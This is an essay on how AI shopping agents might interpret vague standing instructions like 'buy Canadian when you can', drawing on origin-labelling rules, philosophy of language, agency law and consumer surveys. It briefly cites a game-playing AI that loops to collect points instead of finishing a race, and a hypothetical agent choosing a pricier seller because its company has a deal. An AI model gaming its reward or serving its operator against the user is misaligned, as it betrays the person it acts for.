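# Interpreting users' instructions to AI systems by what they would endorse on reflection

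## What an instruction to buy Canadian goods leaves open

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as placing an order. People mostly give agents short instructions, which leave much of the decision open. One family of proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, would have the agent decide the rest by estimating what the user would endorse with better information and more thought. The idea descends from philosophical theories that tie a person's good to what they would want under better conditions. It also raises an old political worry, because a system that acts on what it predicts a person would want can overrule what they actually want.

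Shopping is a useful case for examining the idea because AI agents already do it, with uneven results. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes a trial in which the payments company Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Payment technology is moving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets, though only 23% of adults trust AI to handle a transaction for them. A shopper who forgot to mention gaming can answer if asked, but some instructions raise questions the shopper has no ready answer to.

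"What a user wants" can mean three things. A *stated preference* is what the user says they want. A *revealed preference* is what the user appears to want, judging by their choices. A *reflective preference* is what the user would want, or would approve of an agent doing for them, after specified improvements in information and deliberation. This third preference depends heavily on which improvements are specified, and philosophers disagree about which to include and what the resulting approval amounts to.

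Canadian shoppers show how far what people say can differ from what they do. When the first US tariffs on Canadian goods landed in February 2025, 78% of Canadians told the polling firm Abacus Data that they would avoid American products entirely or buy as few as possible. Nineteen months later the figure was 77%, Coletto (2026) reports in *The Buy Canadian Shopper Has Not Gone Home*. Over the same period, the share who said they had actually bought more Canadian products rose from 53% to 61%, so for many people reported behaviour still lagged behind intention. These figures are self-reported, but spending data examined by the Bank of Canada (2026) also show a shift towards domestic travel and groceries from Canadian companies. However, the grocery measure classifies food by company, so switching to food that an American firm makes in Ontario would not count as buying Canadian. Data on choices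 cannot reveal a preference for "Canadian" goods until somebody has decided what counts as Canadian.

### Four coats

Suppose a user in Toronto tells a shopping agent "buy Canadian when you can". This is a *standing instruction*, which a user gives once and means to apply to many later decisions. It is also an *origin instruction*, which tells the agent to favour or avoid goods or services because of where they come from or who produces them. Some weeks later, the user asks for a winter coat. The agent finds four that are equally warm and in the right size.

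| Coat | Price | Owner | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $240 | Canadian | Sewn in Vietnam |
| B | $310 | American | Sewn in Winnipeg, partly from imported cloth |
| C | $420 | Canadian | Sewn in Canada, with almost all costs Canadian |
| D | $190 | Chinese | Sewn in China |

Suppose the agent orders the cheapest coat that qualifies. If "Canadian" means Canadian ownership, A and C qualify and the agent orders A. If it means Canadian manufacture, B and C qualify and the agent orders B. If it means Canadian content, with nearly all the money spent on making the coat staying in the country, only C qualifies. If the user uses "buy Canadian" to mean avoiding American firms, A, C and D qualify and the agent orders D.

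Ordering D could make sense even though nothing about it is Canadian, because many shoppers who buy Canadian also avoid American goods. In Narrative Research's *A majority of Canadians are seeking out Canadian products* (2025), a survey of 1,232 adults, 63% had recently sought out Canadian products and 53% had checked labels to avoid American ones. If a user's only aim is to keep money away from American companies, B is the one clearly bad choice, though many other people would consider it the obvious Canadian bargain.

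The agent in this example knows who owns each brand and where each coat is sewn. More facts about the coats, such as the cost of every zip, would not bring it closer to a decision. The choice between D and C, which differ in price by $230, depends entirely on how the agent interprets five words in the user's instruction.

### Five gaps

The most visible gap is the meaning of "Canadian", which people seem to judge by several criteria at once. Narrative Research's *Canadian Tire and Tim Hortons are readily identified as the most iconic* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,231 respondents chose the factors that matter when they decide whether a brand is Canadian. They most often chose manufacture in Canada and Canadian ownership. About six in ten also cared whether the company employs Canadians, began in Canada or has its headquarters there, and most cared whether it pays Canadian taxes. Seven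 in ten counted the coffee chain Tim Hortons as Canadian, although Narrative Research's chief executive names it among companies with Canadian roots and foreign owners. Coat C meets nearly everyone's criteria but is the most expensive, so the agent will often have to choose among coats that meet only some of them. The respondents did not say which criterion they would give up first.

The user has not said why they want Canadian goods. Someone who wants to protect garment workers' jobs has a reason to buy B. Someone who wants profits to stay in Canada has a reason to prefer A to B, and someone who wants both has to look at C. *Buy Canadian sentiment still strong amid trade war* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Canadian Grocer, quotes an industry executive, Errol Cerit, who cautions that shoppers often focus on ownership and overlook the jobs that foreign-owned companies support through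 local investment. His point applies to B, but it settles the choice only for a user who cares about jobs. The user's purpose is probably the most useful missing detail, because an agent that knew it could often work out what "Canadian" should cover. However, people can have two or three purposes without having weighed them against each other.

"When you can" might mean whenever a Canadian option exists, whenever the user can afford it, or whenever it costs about the same. Canadian Grocer also reports an August 2026 survey for an industry association in which only 9% of Canadians were willing to pay more than a 10% premium for a Canadian alternative. Coat D, the Chinese coat, costs $190, so a 10% ceiling would allow $209. Coat A costs 26% more than D, B costs 63% more and C costs 121% more. An agent that applied the ceiling would buy D, and the instruction would have no effect in this shop.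 That seems like the wrong interpretation, because people who say "buy Canadian" generally expect to pay something for it. According to Coletto, six in ten Canadians believe Canadian-made products usually cost more than comparable American ones. A figure from a survey about groceries may also not apply to a coat that somebody buys once in five years. It could be too low because the purchase is rare, or too high because the extra $120 for coat B is a lot to pay at once.

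The user also hasn't said which purchases the instruction covers. Abacus found people cancelling American streaming services, cutting back on Amazon, avoiding American petrol stations and calling off trips. Among those for whom a US trip was relevant, the share who had cancelled one rose from 32% to 52%. So for some users, "buy Canadian" clearly covers more than physical goods. It is less clear whether it covers accounting software, or the website through which the agent orders coat C. The agent itself may run on an American company's model, which would be a problem for a user who applies the instruction strictly enough.

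Finally, circumstances can change after a user gives a standing instruction. *More than half of Canadians avoid buying American products* (Newman, 2026) reports that the trade conflict, which began with tariffs, had escalated to import bans by October 2026. After a round of tariff talks collapsed in August 2026, the share of consumers who strongly agreed that they intended to buy only Canadian-made products rose five points in a month, to 24%. If failed talks can raise that share, a settlement might lower it, and the agent would have to judge whether the instruction still applied. Smaller changes matter too, such as the owner of brand A selling it to a firm in Ohio, or the user losing their job and minding the extra $120 much more.

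These gaps are separate, but how an agent fills one affects how it can sensibly fill another. A user who cares about sewing jobs might be willing to pay $120 more than the price of coat D for coat B, but nothing extra for coat A. If the agent asked only how much more the user would pay for a Canadian coat, it would get a number that fits neither.

### Official definitions of origin

An agent could reasonably try to borrow a government's definition of national origin. Canada's Competition Bureau, which enforces the law on misleading advertising, gives two in *Made in Canada claims*. The Bureau will generally not challenge a firm that calls a good a "Product of Canada" if at least 98% of the direct costs of producing it arose in Canada and its last substantial transformation happened there. For "Made in Canada", the cost threshold is 51%, the same condition about the last transformation applies,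 and the firm must add a qualifying statement such as "with imported parts". Neither test depends on who owns the company.

*"Product of Canada" and "Made in Canada" Claims* (2009), an earlier edition of the Competition Bureau's guidelines, counted materials and labour as production costs and usually left out general overhead. Suppose the firm that makes coat B spends $90 on sewing and other Canadian inputs and $60 on imported cloth. The Canadian share is then 90/150, or 60%, and the firm may use "Made in Canada" with a qualifier. If the price of the cloth rises to $90, the share falls to 90/180, or 50%, and the coat misses the threshold, although the same people in Winnipeg are doing the same work for the same pay. A user who cares about those workers' jobs would see no difference between the coat before the price rise and the coat after it.

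The United States has no fixed percentage for a plain "Made in USA" claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires that "all or virtually all" of the product be American. Final assembly and all significant processing must take place in the United States, and the components must have no foreign content or a negligible amount. FTC staff consider cost, but also how much a foreign part matters and how early it entered production. A watch made in a Nevada plant with a cheap Swiss movement fails because it cannot tell the time without the movement. A clock radio is likely to pass even if the plastic in its case began as imported petroleum. Under the same reasoning, even coat C's claim to be Canadian is in some doubt. An imported zip might account for 1% of the coat's costs, well within the 2% that "Product of Canada" allows, but a winter coat needs to close to do a fair part of its job.

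European customs law uses another test. Article 60 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) assigns goods produced in more than one country to the place of their "last, substantial, economically-justified processing or working". A suitably equipped business must do that work, and the work must result in a new product or represent an important stage of manufacture. There is no general cost threshold. The European Commission's *Non-Preferential Rules of Origin* adds that certain minimal operations never confer origin, that some products have binding rules, and that authorities judge the others case by case. If the last country of production does not meet the rule for a product, origin goes to the country that supplied the major portion of the materials, by value or weight. So if sewing counts as the last substantial processing,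 coat B is Canadian however expensive the cloth becomes. Otherwise, the coat could take the origin of its cloth.

Coat B is therefore probably Canadian under the European rule, Canadian with a qualifier under the Bureau's 51% test, and not Canadian enough under the 98% test or any standard like the American one. The results differ because the rules serve different purposes. The European rule has to assign every import a country so that officials can apply duties and embargoes. The FTC regulates what advertisements lead shoppers to believe, and its standard can leave a product with no country to advertise. The United States uses both kinds of test, since its customs officials, like Europe's, go by the last substantial transformation. A product may therefore be exempt from carrying a foreign-origin mark and still not qualify as "Made in USA".

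These rules all concern production and serve a different purpose from the Toronto user's. None of them would select coat A because of its ownership or rule out coat B because its owner is American. An agent that adopts the Bureau's definition has still picked one of the four readings, even though that reading has official backing.

An official threshold doesn't guarantee an accurate label either. Origin claims are voluntary in Canada for most goods, so an unlabelled coat may be thoroughly Canadian, and the Competition Bureau does not approve or certify the claims that sellers make. The Bureau's current guidelines, *“Product of Canada” and “Made in Canada” Claims* (2025), state that deviating from them might not break the law and that the Bureau evaluates each situation separately. According to the Competition Bureau's *Bureau takes action against Moose Knuckles* (2016), the outerwear brand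 was selling parkas as "Made in Canada", for $595 to over $1,000, that were mostly made in Vietnam and elsewhere in Asia. The Bureau alleged that only finishing touches such as trim, zippers and snaps were added in Canada. The law firm BCF explains that the Bureau argued that attaching zippers is not a substantial transformation. The two sides settled before the Competition Tribunal ruled on the question. Moose Knuckles agreed to donate $750,000 to charities over five years and to make clearer that certain parkas contain imported components (Competition Bureau, 2016).

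Many shoppers don't fully understand the labels. Narrative Research asked people who had been seeking out Canadian products which label they would rather buy. "Made in Canada" was preferred by 37% and "Product of Canada" by 23%, while about four in ten would take either. Most said they understood both terms. After the firm told them about the 51% and 98% thresholds, 66% chose "Product of Canada" and about one in ten stayed with "Made in Canada".

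One sentence of information reversed the result. This simple case of a reflective preference gives some support to the idea that an agent should look past the words a user happens to know. An agent told to look for "Made in Canada" labels would serve many of these people better by looking for "Product of Canada" instead. But the question did not mention price. For the coats, preferring "Product of Canada" means paying $420 when the coat from Winnipeg is $310, and a respondent who had considered that too might have gone back to the first answer. Even in a case this small, what users endorse depends on which facts they imagine having.

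### Why a longer instruction moves the gaps

The user could give a more detailed instruction: "Buy goods that meet the 51% test, from companies with majority Canadian owners, if they cost no more than 20% above the cheapest comparable product, until the tariffs end." This is much better by most standards, because it clarifies what "Canadian" covers, sets a price limit and gives an end date. But it rules out coats A (Vietnam), B (American owner), C (too expensive) and D (China), and doesn't cover what to do when no coat qualifies. An agent left to its defaults then buys D, when a user trying to support Canadian industry might well have accepted A or B as second best.

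The new wording would be unclear in other cases too. Someone in Toronto might be selling a second-hand American parka, so no money would go to an American firm. A Canadian company might have a majority of Canadian shareholders in March but not in April. The tariffs might end on steel but stay on lumber. The user can add a clause for each case, but every clause will bring in words like "comparable" or "end" that have unclear cases of their own.

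The philosopher Friedrich Waismann's paper "Verifiability" (1945) gives a general account of this, distinguishing vagueness from what he called *open texture*. "Heap" is vague because people use it inconsistently, and a rule about the number of grains would fix that. "Gold" is not vague in ordinary use, and chemists have good tests for it. But suppose a substance passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. No existing definition would determine whether to call it gold, because nobody had considered the possibility. Open texture is this possibility of vagueness, which always remains because people can close a gap once they notice it but cannot foresee every gap.

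H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and his version is closer to the shopper's problem. In his example, a rule forbidding vehicles in a park plainly excludes ordinary cars, but it is uncertain whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart's explanation was that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are therefore partly unsettled. The person who wrote the park rule had weighed quiet against traffic but not against a child's pleasure in a toy car, so somebody has to make that choice when the case comes up.

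Hart's point about aims is the more troublesome one for an agent. The Toronto user who said "buy Canadian when you can" may not have a full set of wishes about ownership, sewing and price. They may never have weighed a job in Winnipeg against a dividend in Chicago. If so, the agent has no missing detail to recover, and when it models what the user would endorse, it is predicting a decision the user has not yet made. The prediction may still be good, but making it is different from working out what the user meant.

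Longer instructions can still help. A person who knows the field can write them so that the unclear cases rarely matter, and a rigid rule at least makes the agent predictable. Hart thought such predictability meant deciding future cases before knowing what they will involve. That may be tolerable for a coat, since the user can return it. The American rules give some idea of how much drafting can settle. The FTC issued a policy statement in 1997, after consumer research and public comment, and a labelling rule in 2021. Its staff still explain "virtually all" as meaning "negligible" foreign content, and explain "negligible" through examples involving watches, lamps and clock radios. A user talking to a shopping agent will put less effort into instructions that have to cover a much wider range of purchases.

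### What 1,500 people wanted from "truthfulness"

An agent with millions of users might instead give an unclear word the meaning most people give it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, offer evidence on how that would work. They analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each respondent imagined instructing an AI language model and wrote two to five sentences of principles for it to follow in any task. The answers were, in effect, standing instructions, and averaged 40 words.

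Truthfulness was the most common request. It appeared in 49% of the answers, compared with 23% for the next most common value, and no respondent opposed it. But respondents differed on what it requires. Some wanted the model to gather information from all sides and let them draw their own conclusions. Others wanted authoritative sources, preferably the consensus of groups of experts. A smaller group referred to science, or to processes such as peer review and fact-checking. Still others wanted knowledge even where it is unpopular, and rejected "political correctness" or "censorship".

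A model could satisfy all of them with the same answer on most questions, but not on one where experts agree and a vocal minority disputes the consensus. The respondent who asked for expert consensus would consider an even-handed survey of positions untruthful, and the one who asked for all sides would consider a confident summary untruthful. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model, which scores a model's answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them, is unlikely to capture such demands.

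There are two reasons to be cautious about relying on this study. Respondents took a median of 13 minutes to answer about 20 questions, so their answers show what came to mind first and are weak evidence of what they would endorse after thought. Some of the disagreement might disappear if people talked it through. Agreement between the two human coders was also only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). As in the coats example, part of the reason is that the coders had settled but different interpretations of labels such as "helpful" and "customisation".

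Respondents also drew distinctions that a count of values misses. Several wrote that the model should never do something "unless" the user asks for it, which makes the rule a default rather than a prohibition. The instruction "buy Canadian when you can" does not make clear which it is. But most of those who wanted truthfulness wrote only "factual" or "accurate". Their answers do not show which camp they belong to, and some may not belong to any until a disputed question comes up.

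## Reading an instruction by its wording, its intended meaning or past choices

Before estimating what the Toronto user would endorse on reflection, an agent could try simpler guides: the instruction's wording, what the user meant by it, or what the user has bought before. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists all three among six goals that an AI system might align with. The right-hand column below applies his list to the coats.

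| Goal | The agent does what... | The choice of coat depends on... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user instructs it to do | the words "buy Canadian when you can" |
| Expressed intentions | the user intends it to do | what the user meant by those words |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour reveals they prefer | what the user has bought before |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | what the user would pick if they knew more about the coats |
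| Interests | is objectively best for the user | the user's warmth, health and bank balance |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines it | for example, how each firm treats its workers |

Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences all concern the user as they are now. Informed preferences are one kind of reflective preference. Interests and values set standards that the user's own wants may fail to meet. Gabriel favours principles that let the user direct an AI system within limits, which are mainly meant to stop it from helping people harm themselves or others. Choosing a winter coat hardly involves such harm, so an agent that accepted these limits would still have to choose among the four coats.

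### The wording

Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that agents should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way, and gives two familiar examples. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. An AI system that researchers had trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A shopping agent could make a similar mistake. The instruction "Buy Canadian when you can" does not limit purchases to times when the user needs something, so an extremely literal agent might start buying Canadian products at once and stop only when the money ran out.

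Still, one good reason to stay close to an instruction's wording is that other people can check whether the agent did. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and takes the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. If the instruction was "buy the cheapest one", anyone who sees both offers can tell that the agent broke it. But if the agent was supposed to buy whatever the user would be happiest with, the company can hide its conflict of interest by saying that the more expensive seller had better reviews. Literal rules are also easier to correct, because a user who dislikes the result has a fair idea which words to change.

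These advantages depend on it being clear what the words apply to, as it is with "less than $500" but not with "Canadian". On a literal reading, the instruction probably excludes coat D and clearly includes coat C. If "when you can" means "whenever it is possible", the agent must buy C, because the user has $420. But on that reading it would also have to buy C at $4,200 if the user's card allowed it. If "when you can" means "at a reasonable price", somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Coats A and B then become options again, and the wording gives no basis for ranking a Canadian owner above a sewing room in Winnipeg.

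Literal reading works best for the parts of an instruction that contain a number or a name. It also suits limits that the user never wants the agent to cross, where certainty may be worth a few silly results. For the rest of the instruction, the agent needs to know what the user meant.

### What the speaker meant

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people mean more than their words. In "Meaning" (1957) he proposed, roughly, that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce a response in a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains how listeners work out what a speaker intends. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which involves being relevant and clear, saying enough but not too much, and saying only what the speaker has grounds to believe. In one of Grice's examples, a driver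 has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if they thought it was shut, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks it is, or at least may be, open.

An agent can work out much of what "buy Canadian when you can" means by the same reasoning. The user would have little reason to give the instruction if following it never cost anything, so they are probably willing to pay something extra. But there is probably a limit, because "only buy Canadian" would have been a shorter and clearer way to ask for Canadian goods at any price. The first inference counts against D, and the second raises doubts about C, which costs more than twice as much as D. The agent can also rule out the maple syrup, since people who give a shopping assistant a rule about origin normally mean it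 to apply to things they have asked for.

These inferences depend on what the agent knows about the speaker. Western Grocer's *Canadian Made 2025* repeats a newspaper interview with a shopper who wanted oranges, saw American ones on sale, and bought Indian ones from a couple of rows away. He said he would otherwise have gone without. If that shopper told an agent to "buy Canadian", coat D might suit him. Gabriel similarly writes that to follow an intention, an AI system may have to understand things that are independent of it, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. An agent that knew nothing about the trade conflict would have no reason to suspect that "Canadian" could mean "not American".

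The choice between A and B is harder. Grice's account explains how a listener recognises an intention, but here, as with Hart's toy car, there may be none to recognise. Gabriel cites Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial and filled in as needed. The user may have a real plan to support Canada through their shopping, but may not have decided whether that means buying from Canadian-owned companies or buying products made in Canada. An agent that fills in this detail is already taking a small step towards a reflective preference, since it is imagining what the user would choose after only a minute's thought about the two coats.

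### What a reasonable agent may do

The law has a standard for people who act for others on incomplete instructions. In the United States, lawyers usually look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Its "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, the "principal", and under the principal's control. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) ties the agent's authority to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has communicated.

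Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), allows an agent to do what the principal's communications designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, an interpretation that reflects this meaning is reasonable. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the word in context. The context includes the agent's duty of loyalty, so a broker could not resolve a doubt in favour of the seller who pays the bigger commission. An agent who knew the man with the oranges could therefore defend buying him coat D, but the same purchase would be hard to defend if the principal were a stranger who had only said "buy Canadian".

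Open Casebook's worked examples show the limits of implied authority. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, because the job requires it. But if the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and adds a clause requiring arbitration of any claim about the bullying Paul suffered there, Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. By the same reasoning, a shopping agent could probably pay for delivery of the coat, but not open a store credit card in the user's name to get 10% off.

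The standard is less helpful when several options are reasonable. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS costs $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of further direction. Presumably an assistant who chose UPS would have had it too. The standard separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones but does not rank the acceptable ones. An agent could defend buying either A or B as a fair reading of "Canadian", so the standard would not help it find the coat the user would prefer.

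This is partly because the law has to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Riedl and Desai explain that if the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the extra $50. An AI system has no money and doesn't fear being sued. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and warn against treating software as a legal agent.

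In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, whereas some other people in positions of trust are substitutes who must act in somebody's best interests. The agent has to interpret instructions in light of the principal's *present* wishes. An agent with a standing instruction to buy Canadian goods should therefore stop paying extra for them after the tariffs end if it has good reason to think the user has stopped caring. But it also should not act on wishes the principal doesn't yet have and might acquire only after a long talk about the garment industry. A human agent who bought coat C because the principal would eventually come round to it would be behaving more like a trustee, a role the principal never asked them to take.

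### Past choices

A user who can't say what they mean by "Canadian" has probably still made hundreds of purchases. Purchases require no self-report and, unlike survey answers, cost the buyer money. Gabriel adds that an agent that learns from behaviour could respond to new situations in real time, and that economists have studied the approach thoroughly. If the user's last three coats all came from Canadian-owned brands that manufacture abroad, that is decent evidence for coat A, and may well be better evidence than the user's answer to an abstract question about ownership.

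A purchase is usually consistent with many preferences. Gabriel calls this the problem of "degeneracy", following the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Suppose the user once paid $6 for Canadian jam when an imported jar cost $5, and later bought imported boots for $150 when a Canadian pair cost $250. If the user will pay up to a fixed sum extra for anything Canadian, that limit is at least $1 and less than $100, so coat B, at $120 more than D, is too expensive. If the limit is a percentage, it is at least 20% and less than 67%, so B, at 63% more, might be acceptable. The user may also have bought the Canadian jam because it was nicer. Or they may care about farmers but not factories, in which case neither purchase is relevant to coats.

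More data would rule out some of these explanations, but Gabriel doubts that anyone can choose among the rest without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices people have faced. A user who has never come across a coat like B, whose maker has an American owner and a Canadian workforce, has never revealed a preference about one.

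Gabriel also has three objections that would apply even if the inference were perfect. First, people have preferences for things that harm them, whether through ignorance, addiction, giving too little weight to the future, or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about other people's conduct, such as their sexuality or private behaviour, and sometimes want others to fail. Third, preferences adapt to deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person who has had a life of misfortune, with few opportunities and little hope, may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. A user who was poor for years will have a long record of buying the cheapest coat. An agent that learned from that record could treat those purchases as a matter of taste and keep ordering coats like D after the user found a better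 job.

These objections seem right, but they apply to taking any of a person's current wants at face value, whether the person states them or acts on them. A smoker can ask for cigarettes as well as buy them. Somebody who dislikes a nationality can express that in an instruction about where products come from, and some such instructions may express little else. People who are used to having little may also ask for little, and Gabriel accepts that combining preferences with expressed intentions would not solve this problem. Purchases differ from instructions in how much they depend on the price, what the shop had in stock and what the shopper knew.

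### What people say and what they buy

The most careful evidence on origin labels comes from the United States. *Do “Made in USA” Claims Matter?* (Kong and Rao, 2021) first looks at four brands that removed a "Made in USA" claim from their packaging after the FTC investigated them. Weekly sales fell by 2% for Gorilla Glue, 6% for Loctite glues and nearly 20% for Tramontina cookware, while Gorilla Tape's sales showed a decline in trend, according to Chicago Booth's *The ‘Made-in-USA’ Label Boosts Prices, but Just a Little*. These declines suggest that shoppers gave the claim some weight, though the brands may also have lost sales for other reasons, such as bad publicity from the investigations.

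According to INFORMS's *Do “Made in USA” Claims Make a Difference in Marketing Results?*, Kong and Rao therefore sold 912 American-made screen protectors for phones and watches in three-day eBay auctions, varying only whether the listing included the claim. The average price was 26 cents, and protectors with the claim sold for 7 cents more, a premium of 28%. Auction prices reflect the most eager bidders, so Kong and Rao also estimated what everybody else would have paid, including people who looked at a listing and did not bid. The claim made a few people slightly more likely to place no value on the product. Among people who did value it, the claim raised willingness to pay by 44%.

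This is good evidence that an origin claim can change what people pay when nothing else differs. It is weaker evidence about coats, because seven cents is a small amount to pay on principle. Rao thinks a laptop would be unlikely to command a 28% premium.

The showerhead company Afina tested a much larger premium in 2025. Its founder, Ramon van Meer, sells showerheads made in Asia and wanted to know whether it would pay to move production to the United States. According to GBH's *What a Texas showerhead salesman discovered about 'Made in the USA' labels* (2025), he estimated that an American supply chain would raise the price by about 85%, and offered both versions on his website for two weeks. More than 25,000 people visited. Axios (2025) reports that 584 people bought the Asian version at $129 and nobody bought the American one at $239. If those buyers were typical of Afina's customers,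 the share willing to pay the premium is unlikely to be much above half a percent.

That zero supports only limited conclusions. Visitors to the site of a company that sells imported showerheads may care less than most people about American manufacturing. Van Meer tested only one premium, so the result doesn't show how many would have paid 10% or 30% more. He also didn't ask the visitors what they thought about American goods, so the test can't show that any of them acted against their opinions. Coat B costs 63% more than coat D, a premium between the 28% that eBay bidders paid on a trinket and the 85% that Afina's customers refused. Neither result helps the agent much in predicting what a shopper who has asked for Canadian goods would do.

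The Canadian evidence is closer to the user's case, and the gap between what people said and what they bought looks large at first. Farm Credit Canada, a lender to the farming and food industries, cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of Canadians felt motivated to avoid American products and 43% were making significant changes to their grocery habits. Western Grocer reports another poll in which 59% said they were actively boycotting American goods. The Bank of Canada studied the purchases that about 10,000 households recorded by scanning barcodes. Between January and March 2025, Canadian products' share of food spending rose by about two percentage points, and the American share fell by a similar amount. The shift lasted through the summer.

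Other figures for groceries vary. Canadian Grocer's *Grocery aisle of flags, cart of reality* reports that in the three months to 19 April 2025, sales of Canadian food rose 4.4% from a year earlier and sales of American food fell 4.1%. Retail Insider's *Canadian Boycott of U.S. Goods Gains Measurable Traction* (2026) reports double-digit falls in the volume of American products, but cites unnamed industry sources. Dubey (2026) found in *Buy Canadian movement at grocers could ramp up again during trade talks* that many shoppers had gone back to the cheapest option whatever its origin, though in Abacus's later survey more people than before said they bought Canadian.

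A two-point shift is compatible with most Canadians truthfully saying they are boycotting American goods, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose American products made up 10% of food spending, and 60% of households replaced a third of theirs. The American share would fall by two points, and every household that claimed to be boycotting would be telling the truth, at least about the products it could replace. The Bank found no comparable shift outside food, and Canadian substitutes there are often harder to find, which is a reason not to infer much about someone's preferences in coats from a record of buying imported clothes. The food figures may also overstate how much people's values changed, because Canada's counter-tariffs raised the price of some American products, such as orange juice, and gave shoppers a financial reason to switch.

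Larger effects appear where researchers can match individual buyers to their views. Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, used transactions from a payment card company that cover about 20% of American consumption. They identified 116 times a firm took a controversial stance on a social issue, such as racial justice or reproductive rights, and inferred people's views from their donations to political and charitable groups. They then estimated what each firm's sales would have been without the stance, using its earlier sales and those of thousands of other firms. In the month after a widely known stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the firm, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The differences shrank but were still there a year later.

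Conway and Boxell use these results to challenge the suspicion that what people say about ethical shopping is "cheap talk", and the results do count against a strong version of it. However, people who donate to causes have already shown they will spend money on their opinions. Going to another shop after a controversy may also cost them very little, whereas coat C costs $230 more than coat D.

### Why the gap doesn't show which preference is real

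Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied the attitude–behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li (2026) argues in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that behaviour doesn't necessarily show what people really want, because their circumstances constrain what they do, they may be trading one value off against another, and they behave inconsistently when they are uncertain. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

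What people say they prefer and what they choose often don't conflict. Someone who tells a pollster that they prefer American-made goods, and then buys an imported showerhead for $129 instead of an American-made one for $110 more, has not contradicted themselves. The pollster asked only about origin, while the purchase also involved price. Both answers could be sincere, and an agent would need both, because the statement shows which origin the user prefers and the purchase shows that there is a limit to how much extra they will pay for it.

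Shoppers may also misunderstand the labels, as Narrative Research's survey showed. Little research has examined what such labels mean to people, and according to MSUToday (2025), a study led by Jef Richards of Michigan State University was only the second peer-reviewed one to do so for "Made in USA" claims. A user who has bought ten "Made in Canada" jackets might care about Canadian cloth and not know that the label allows imported cloth. Those purchases would then reflect a mistake, and an agent that copied them would repeat it.

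Conversely, what people say can be the less reliable guide. People can tell a polling firm that they are boycotting American goods without having to do it, and during a trade conflict they may be slightly embarrassed to say anything else. Some users will give the agent its instruction for similar reasons and be annoyed when it follows the instruction and buys a $420 coat.

For an agent, though, the instruction is more than another survey answer, because the user may have given it in response to the gap between what they say they want and what they buy. Someone who regrets always buying the cheapest coat has a good reason to hand the decision to software along with a rule. If the agent then studies their purchases, concludes that they really prefer cheap coats and orders D, it restores the habit they were trying to break. Another user with the same purchase history and the same instruction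 might be happy with D, having said "buy Canadian" without much thought.

The user's next action would help to tell these two people apart, but not always enough. Suppose the agent buys coat C and the user sends it back. The user may have discovered that they never cared that much about Canadian manufacturing, or they may have opened the parcel on the day the rent was due and wish a month later that they had kept the coat. To decide which reaction reflects the user's real preference, the agent needs a view about which conditions make a person's judgement more trustworthy, and it can't get that view from the returned parcel or the original five words.

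## What it means to endorse something on reflection

Philosophers who ask which of a person's judgements deserve more trust often imagine an improved version of that person, someone who knows more or thinks more clearly, and ask what that version would want. Most of them did this to explain what is good for people or what people have reason to do. Their theories share a form that also suits an agent acting for a user:

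*Doing X fits person P's reflective preference if P, improved in ways I, would want X done for P as P actually is.*

In "the user would endorse X on reflection", X is what the agent does, described in enough detail. A user might endorse "buying a coat made in Canada" but reject a particular Canadian coat because it is mustard yellow. The description may also have to include how the agent acts, since a user could like the coat but object to the agent ordering it without asking.

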